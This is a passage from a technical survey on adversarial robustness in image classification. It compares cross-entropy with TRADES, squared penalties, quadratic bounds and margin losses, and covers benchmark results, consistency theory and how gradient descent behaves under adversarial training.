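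Limits that vary from image to image address the cause more directly. A limit no larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$ never forces an error. In the one-dimensional example, limits of 5 and 1 put the boundary in exactly the right place. But $\varepsilon^*(x)$ is hard to find. An obvious estimate is half the distance to the nearest training example of another class. In the example, this estimate is 3 for both points, which brings back the error.

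Correct limits would not be enough for photographs either. A limit of just under 19 for the goldfinch would exclude the pineapple, but the network might still react to larger, harmless noise. Avoiding both problems requires a measure of distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task. With the measure and one labelled example per class, one could classify every image correctly by assigning it the class of the nearest example.

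## Whether the loss matters once networks train on adversarial examples

Replacing cross-entropy while training on unaltered photographs has not produced a network that withstands the usual attacks. Adversarial training does the opposite: it normally keeps cross-entropy and changes the photographs. With the loss written out, the objective of Madry and colleagues is

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \big[ -\log p_y(x+\delta;\theta) \big],$$

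where $p_y(x+\delta;\theta)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class of the altered image. Ordinary training is the special case $\epsilon = 0$. With a larger $\epsilon$, the probability must be high everywhere within the limit, but the formula for the loss stays the same.

### How robust the best networks are

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared ordinary networks with 186 adversarially trained ones from RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. The table shows the most robust network for each dataset, and its last column gives the highest accuracy of any ordinary network.

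| Dataset and $\ell_\infty$ limit | Accuracy, % | Robust accuracy, % | Best ordinary accuracy, % |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.3 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.1 | 44.8 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8 | 62.1 | 91.0 |

An attacker can still fool the best CIFAR-10 network on about 18% of test images that it would otherwise classify correctly. The robust networks also make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary ones. Part of that gap comes from comparing different architectures, so Bunzel also matched each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture. The robust networks were still less accurate, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

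All three networks in the table use MeanSparse, which simplifies a network's features after adversarial training. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reports that Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without it. Their loss was TRADES, which combines cross-entropy with a penalty for changing the answer under attack. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) note in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that several other leading CIFAR-10 recipes also use TRADES. On ImageNet, the most robust network is a Swin-L, a type of transformer. Reznik and colleagues tested a Swin-L trained on three-step PGD attacks at 4/255. Such training normally minimises plain cross-entropy on the attacked images, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *PRBench*.

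So cross-entropy does not prevent a network from becoming robust, whether a penalty accompanies it, as in TRADES, or it is the whole loss.

Closing the remaining gap with current methods would take a huge amount of computation. The CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic images, using more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. They estimate that matching human performance of around 90% would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

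### TRADES and squared penalties

Another loss might still do better in the same role. TRADES separates the two things that adversarial training asks for, a correct answer and a stable one:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[ -\log p_y(x) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big) \Big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the probabilities on the attacked image are from those on the original:

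$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The KL divergence penalty in TRADES doesn't use the label, so it is low whenever the network's answer is stable, even if that answer is wrong. The number $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. TRADES is still close to cross-entropy, because the KL divergence is the cross-entropy on the attacked image, with the network's own probabilities on the original image as the label, minus a term that doesn't depend on the attack.

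In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) moved further from cross-entropy by replacing the KL divergence with squared error.

| Probabilities under attack | KL divergence | Squared distance |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.01, 0.99 | 2.62 | 0.95 |
| 0.0001, 0.9999 | 5.84 | 0.98 |

The KL divergence and the squared distance penalize moderate changes almost equally. As the attack becomes more damaging, the KL divergence keeps growing while the squared distance levels off, which prevents a few badly affected images from dominating the training. Pang, Lin and colleagues argued that the conflict between robustness and accuracy depends partly on how researchers define robust error. Bunzel agrees that newer networks have narrowed the gap in ordinary accuracy, but finds that it is still substantial.

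You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, put the square on the logits instead. Let $z$ be the logits on the original image and $z'$ those on the attacked one. Cross-entropy is a smooth function of the logits, so Taylor's theorem bounds its value at $z'$ by its value at $z$, its slope there and its greatest curvature. The matrix of second derivatives is $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, and its largest eigenvalue never exceeds ½. This gives

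$$L(z') \le L(z) + (z'-z)^\top (p - \mathbf 1_y) + \tfrac14 \|z'-z\|^2,$$

where $\mathbf 1_y$ is the one-hot label. The trainer minimises the right-hand side.

For example, suppose an attack changes the cat photograph's logits from 3, 1 and 0 to 2, 2 and 0. The original loss is 0.17, the slope term is $0.156 + 0.114 = 0.27$, and the squared term is $\tfrac14 \times 2 = 0.5$. The bound is therefore 0.94, while the true loss is 0.76. The bound becomes much looser for larger changes, because it grows with the square of the change in the logits while cross-entropy grows only in proportion to it. Training on the bound therefore penalizes changes in the logits more heavily than training on cross-entropy does.

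You and Lee trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with each loss, using ten-step attacks. The PGD column gives accuracy under a 50-step attack run from each of ten starting points. Both attacks have a limit of 8/255.

| Training | Accuracy, % | PGD, % | AutoAttack, % | Hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 94.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Cross-entropy on attacked images | 81.5 | 51.8 | 48.3 | 2.34 |
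| TRADES | 82.1 | 52.8 | 50.2 | 3.50 |
| Quadratic bound throughout | 80.2 | 53.4 | 49.9 | 2.64 |
| Quadratic bound, fading into cross-entropy | 82.8 | 51.6 | 49.0 | 2.64 |

Training on attacked images with cross-entropy raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 48 points. Changing the loss as well adds at most another 1.8. TRADES achieves that gain without lowering ordinary accuracy, but training takes about 50% longer. It also generates its training images by maximizing KL divergence instead of cross-entropy, so the gain may come partly from the different images. The quadratic bound achieves nearly the same gain in less time, but using it throughout lowers ordinary accuracy by 1.3 points. Its accuracy is higher than that of TRADES under PGD but lower under AutoAttack, so the ranking of losses can depend on the attack even among adversarially trained networks.

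The quadratic bound is mainly meant for faster training with single-step attacks. Adding it to one such method, N-FGSM, raised robust accuracy from 45.2% to 47.0%. Adding it to another, FGSM-RS, lowered robust accuracy from 43.3% to 38.5% and ordinary accuracy by 13 points. You and Lee attribute both drops to the poor adversarial examples that FGSM-RS produces, because smoothing the network around them doesn't help.

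The advantage of a new loss may also shrink as the training set grows. Huang and colleagues list results for IKL, a modified KL divergence. On CIFAR-10 without synthetic images, IKL raised robust accuracy by 1.9 points over the baseline. With 20 million synthetic images and a slightly different network, it raised robust accuracy by 0.4 points over TRADES and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.3 points. Without IKL, TRADES gained 4 points of robust accuracy from longer training and an increase from 1 million to 20 million synthetic images.

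These gains are smaller than the one Pang and colleagues first reported for adversarial training with the Max-Mahalanobis loss, but they are more credible because they were measured under AutoAttack. The earlier gain did not hold up when it was re-tested.

### When a low loss guarantees few errors

Trainers want to minimise adversarial error, the share of inputs for which some permitted change produces a wrong answer. They can't do this directly, because the error on each input is either 0 or 1, which gives no useful gradient. They minimise a surrogate loss instead, so they need some assurance that lowering it also lowers adversarial error.

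Cross-entropy gives one simple assurance. If the network's answer is wrong, some other class has at least as high a probability as the correct one, so the correct class has at most ½. The loss is then at least $\log 2$, or 0.69. Averaging over the images gives

$$\text{adversarial error} \le \frac{\text{average worst-case cross-entropy}}{\log 2}.$$

If the average worst-case loss is 0.1, an attacker can fool the network on at most 14.4% of images. This bound requires the true maximum loss within the perturbation limit, but PGD finds only a lower estimate of it.

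This is enough when the loss can get close to zero. When it can't, because some inputs are ambiguous or the network is too limited, trainers need a stronger assurance: a classifier whose loss is near the lowest attainable should also have an error near the lowest attainable. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, proved this for cross-entropy without an attacker. If the family of classifiers is flexible enough,

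$$\text{error} - \text{lowest error} \le \sqrt{2\,(\text{loss} - \text{lowest loss})}.$$

A classifier whose average loss is within 0.005 of the lowest possible therefore has an error rate at most 10 percentage points above the lowest possible.

The equivalent statement can fail when there is an attacker. According to Zhong's *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), Bao, Scott and Sugiyama showed in 2020 that no convex surrogate has this property for linear classifiers. A loss is convex if its value at the midpoint between any two scores is at most the average of its values at those scores. The logistic, square and hinge losses are all convex.

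### A case where convex losses choose the wrong classifier

The problem appears even with a single ambiguous input. Suppose 55% of the examples at this input are positive and 45% are negative. A linear classifier with weights of length 1 gives the input a score $s$. An attacker can move the input by an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5, and so raise or lower the score by up to 0.5.

If $s$ is above 0.5, the attacker cannot change its sign, so the classifier gets every positive example right and every negative one wrong, for an adversarial error of 45%. If $s$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, the attacker can make the classifier wrong on every example, and the error is 100%. The best classifier therefore keeps $s$ above 0.5 and always predicts the positive class.

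Now train on the logistic loss. The attacker lowers the score of each positive example by 0.5 and raises that of each negative one by the same amount, so the average worst-case loss is

$$0.55\,\log\big(1+e^{-(s-0.5)}\big) + 0.45\,\log\big(1+e^{\,s+0.5}\big).$$

| Score $s$ | Adversarial error, % | Worst-case logistic loss |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 0.974 |
| 0.27 | 100 | 0.966 |
| 0.6 | 45 | 0.979 |
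| 1 | 45 | 1.026 |

The loss is lowest at a score of about 0.27, where every example fails. Raising the score further increases the loss on the negative examples faster than it reduces the loss on the positive ones. Training therefore produces a score near zero, which an attacker can push to either side.

The square loss has the same problem. With targets of ±1, its worst-case average is lowest at a score of $s = 0.15$. If the labels are split exactly evenly, the worst-case average of any convex loss that depends on the label times the score is convex in $s$ and symmetric about zero, so it always has a minimum at $s = 0$. The problem comes from convexity, which the square loss shares with cross-entropy.

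A more flexible classifier can avoid the problem in the 55–45 case by giving the same score everywhere within the attacker's reach, so that the attack has no effect. The logistic loss is then lowest at a constant score of $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or 0.20, which makes the answer always positive and the error 45%. But with evenly split labels, a classifier whose score varies between, say, −0.001 and 0.001 has almost the lowest possible convex loss, and an attacker can still make it give either answer. Cases like this explain why the negative result extends beyond linear classifiers. Zhong reports that convex worst-case losses allow no useful bound of this type for most families of classifiers in practical use.

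The counterexample matters when the labels are ambiguous, or when the attack is large enough to move images of different classes to the same point. Photographs with clear labels do not create this problem by themselves. If some classifier in the family can separate the classes even under attack, scaling up its logits brings the worst-case cross-entropy as close to zero as we like, and the simple bound with $\log 2$ then applies.

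### Losses that level off

The theoretical remedy is a loss that doesn't keep growing as an example fails more badly. Mao and colleagues use a margin loss that is 1 when the score for the correct side is zero or less, falls linearly to 0 at a chosen score $\rho$, and remains 0 above it. With $\rho = 0.1$ in the example above, the worst-case average is 1 at a score of 0.27 and 0.45 at a score of 0.6, so training on this loss would correctly choose 0.6.

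With several classes, they add up this margin loss over the wrong classes and apply a function such as $\log(1+u)$ to the sum. They prove that the excess adversarial error is at most a constant times the excess surrogate loss, apart from terms that vanish in many common cases. For the logarithm, the paper gives the constant as $\log 2$, but it should be $1/\log 2$, because a classifier with two equal logits can count as wrong on an example, for an error of 1, with a surrogate loss of only $\log 2$.

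But a loss that levels off has no gradient on the examples that fail worst, which makes it hard to train on. Mao and colleagues therefore minimise a smoother upper bound. In its simplest form it is

$$-\log p_y(x) + \nu \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|,$$

where $g(x)$ lists the gaps between the correct logit and each of the others, and $\nu$ sets the size of the penalty. This is cross-entropy on the original image plus a penalty for moving the logits, so it has much the same structure as TRADES.

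The guarantee for the smooth version can hold even when the attacker succeeds every time. It compares the smooth loss of the trained network with the lowest possible *margin* loss. Since the smooth loss is larger, the difference may stay well above zero even after perfect training. In the ambiguous example with $\nu = 1$, the penalty is 0.5 for every linear classifier with weights of length 1, so it doesn't affect which one has the lowest loss. The logistic part alone therefore determines the score, which is 0.20, and the attacker again succeeds every time.

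The smooth loss nevertheless did slightly better than TRADES in experiments. Mao and colleagues used the same architectures and training procedure as the published TRADES results they compared against. They trained without extra data and averaged their results over three runs. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers, and WRN stands for Wide ResNet.

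| Dataset and network | TRADES: accuracy, % | TRADES: robust, % | Smooth loss: accuracy, % | Smooth loss: robust, % |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 84.3 | 55.2 | 84.5 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 85.3 | 57.1 | 86.2 | 57.8 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.6 | 29.9 | 63.1 | 31.1 |
| SVHN, WRN-34-20 | 93.0 | 57.8 | 94.0 | 58.1 |

Robust accuracy rises by 0.3 to 1.1 points, and ordinary accuracy rises too. Under PGD, the larger CIFAR-10 network gains 1.45 points, twice its gain under AutoAttack.

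These gains seem to come from the penalty on moving logits, so they are not evidence against cross-entropy. For the CIFAR-10 results, Mao and colleagues replaced cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, with a steeper loss from the same family, $(p_y^{-0.6} - 1)/0.6$, but they report that cross-entropy gave similar results. When they compared five losses from this family without attacks, cross-entropy had the highest accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

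### The lowest loss any classifier can reach

When a network's worst-case loss stays high, the cause may be the network, the training or the data. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) shows how to compute the lowest worst-case loss that a classifier of any form could reach. Earlier methods did this only for the error rate. The new results cover a wide range of convex losses, including cross-entropy and the square loss. For a finite dataset, the calculation becomes a finite convex optimisation problem.

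The simplest case has one cat photograph and one dog photograph, close enough for an attacker to turn both into the same image. Whatever probability $v$ a classifier gives to "cat" there, its average loss on the two is at least

$$\tfrac12\big[-\log v - \log(1-v)\big] \ge \log 2 .$$

The best choice is $v = ½$, and it would be the same under the square loss. If one tenth of a dataset consists of such pairs, no classifier can bring the average worst-case cross-entropy below 0.069. This overlap comes from the data and the size limit, so changing the loss can't remove it.

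For cross-entropy, García Trillos and García Trillos also derive the form of the best robust classifier. Under a fixed size limit, each training example $x$ of class $i$ receives a number $\phi_i(x)$ from the optimisation. The probability of class $i$ at any image $\tilde x$ within reach of the training data is then

$$p_i(\tilde x) = \frac{e^{z_i(\tilde x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(\tilde x)}}, \qquad z_i(\tilde x) = \max_{x \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } \tilde x} \phi_i(x).$$

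The best possible classifier is a softmax that gives a class zero probability if an attacker can't reach the image from any example of that class. If the attacker can reach the image from only one class, that class gets a probability of 1. Neither cross-entropy nor the softmax rules out this classifier.

The bounds cannot show which loss makes real networks more robust. A cross-entropy of 0.069 and a squared error of 0.05 are on different scales, and the calculation allows classifiers that networks might not be able to represent or that training might not find.

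### Where gradient descent leads under attack

For linear classifiers, researchers can also work out which robust solution gradient descent finds. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $c$, the attacker's best move against a linear classifier lowers the correct-class score by $c\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training with the logistic loss therefore minimises

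$$\sum_i \log\Big(1 + e^{-y_i w^\top x_i + c\|w\|_1}\Big).$$

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, studied this problem for data that a linear classifier can separate even under attack. They proved that, with any constant step size, the direction of the weights approaches the one with the widest margin *after* the attack:

$$\max_{\|w\|_2 = 1}\; \min_i \big( y_i w^\top x_i - c\|w\|_1 \big).$$

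Earlier work had shown this only for extremely small steps. The result is the counterpart of Soudry and colleagues' theorem for training examples that the attacker has moved.

In their two-point example, the classifier has no bias and both points, (½, ¼) and (½, ½), are positive. Ordinary training moves the weights toward the direction (2, 1). The nearest point, (½, ¼), then has a score of 1.25, and an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size $\varepsilon$ lowers it by $3\varepsilon$, so the attacker needs a perturbation of 0.42. Under adversarial training with $c = ¼$, the attacker moves the two points to (¼, 0) and (¼, ¼). The widest margin for the moved points is in the direction (1, 0), which ignores the second coordinate. The attacker now needs a perturbation of 0.5, the most that any linear classifier through the origin could require here.

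In the same example, training approaches the best direction slowly. The moved point (¼, 0) affects only the first weight, while (¼, ¼) keeps adding a little to the second. After $t$ steps, the first weight has grown to about $4\log t$ and the second to about $4\log\log t$. The ratio of the second to the first tends to zero, but it is still about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. Feng and Paudice prove that the distance from the best direction always shrinks at least as fast as this ratio, $\log\log t/\log t$, up to a constant factor.

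Larger steps speed up ordinary logistic regression but are less dependable in adversarial training. In the ordinary case, the loss goes up and down at first but eventually falls steadily, and it can fall as fast as $1/T^2$ over $T$ steps. For adversarial training, Feng and Paudice show that for any attack size and any number of steps, there is a dataset on which the loss is still above its lowest possible value by an amount that depends only on the attack size. On such data, the loss also rises infinitely often.
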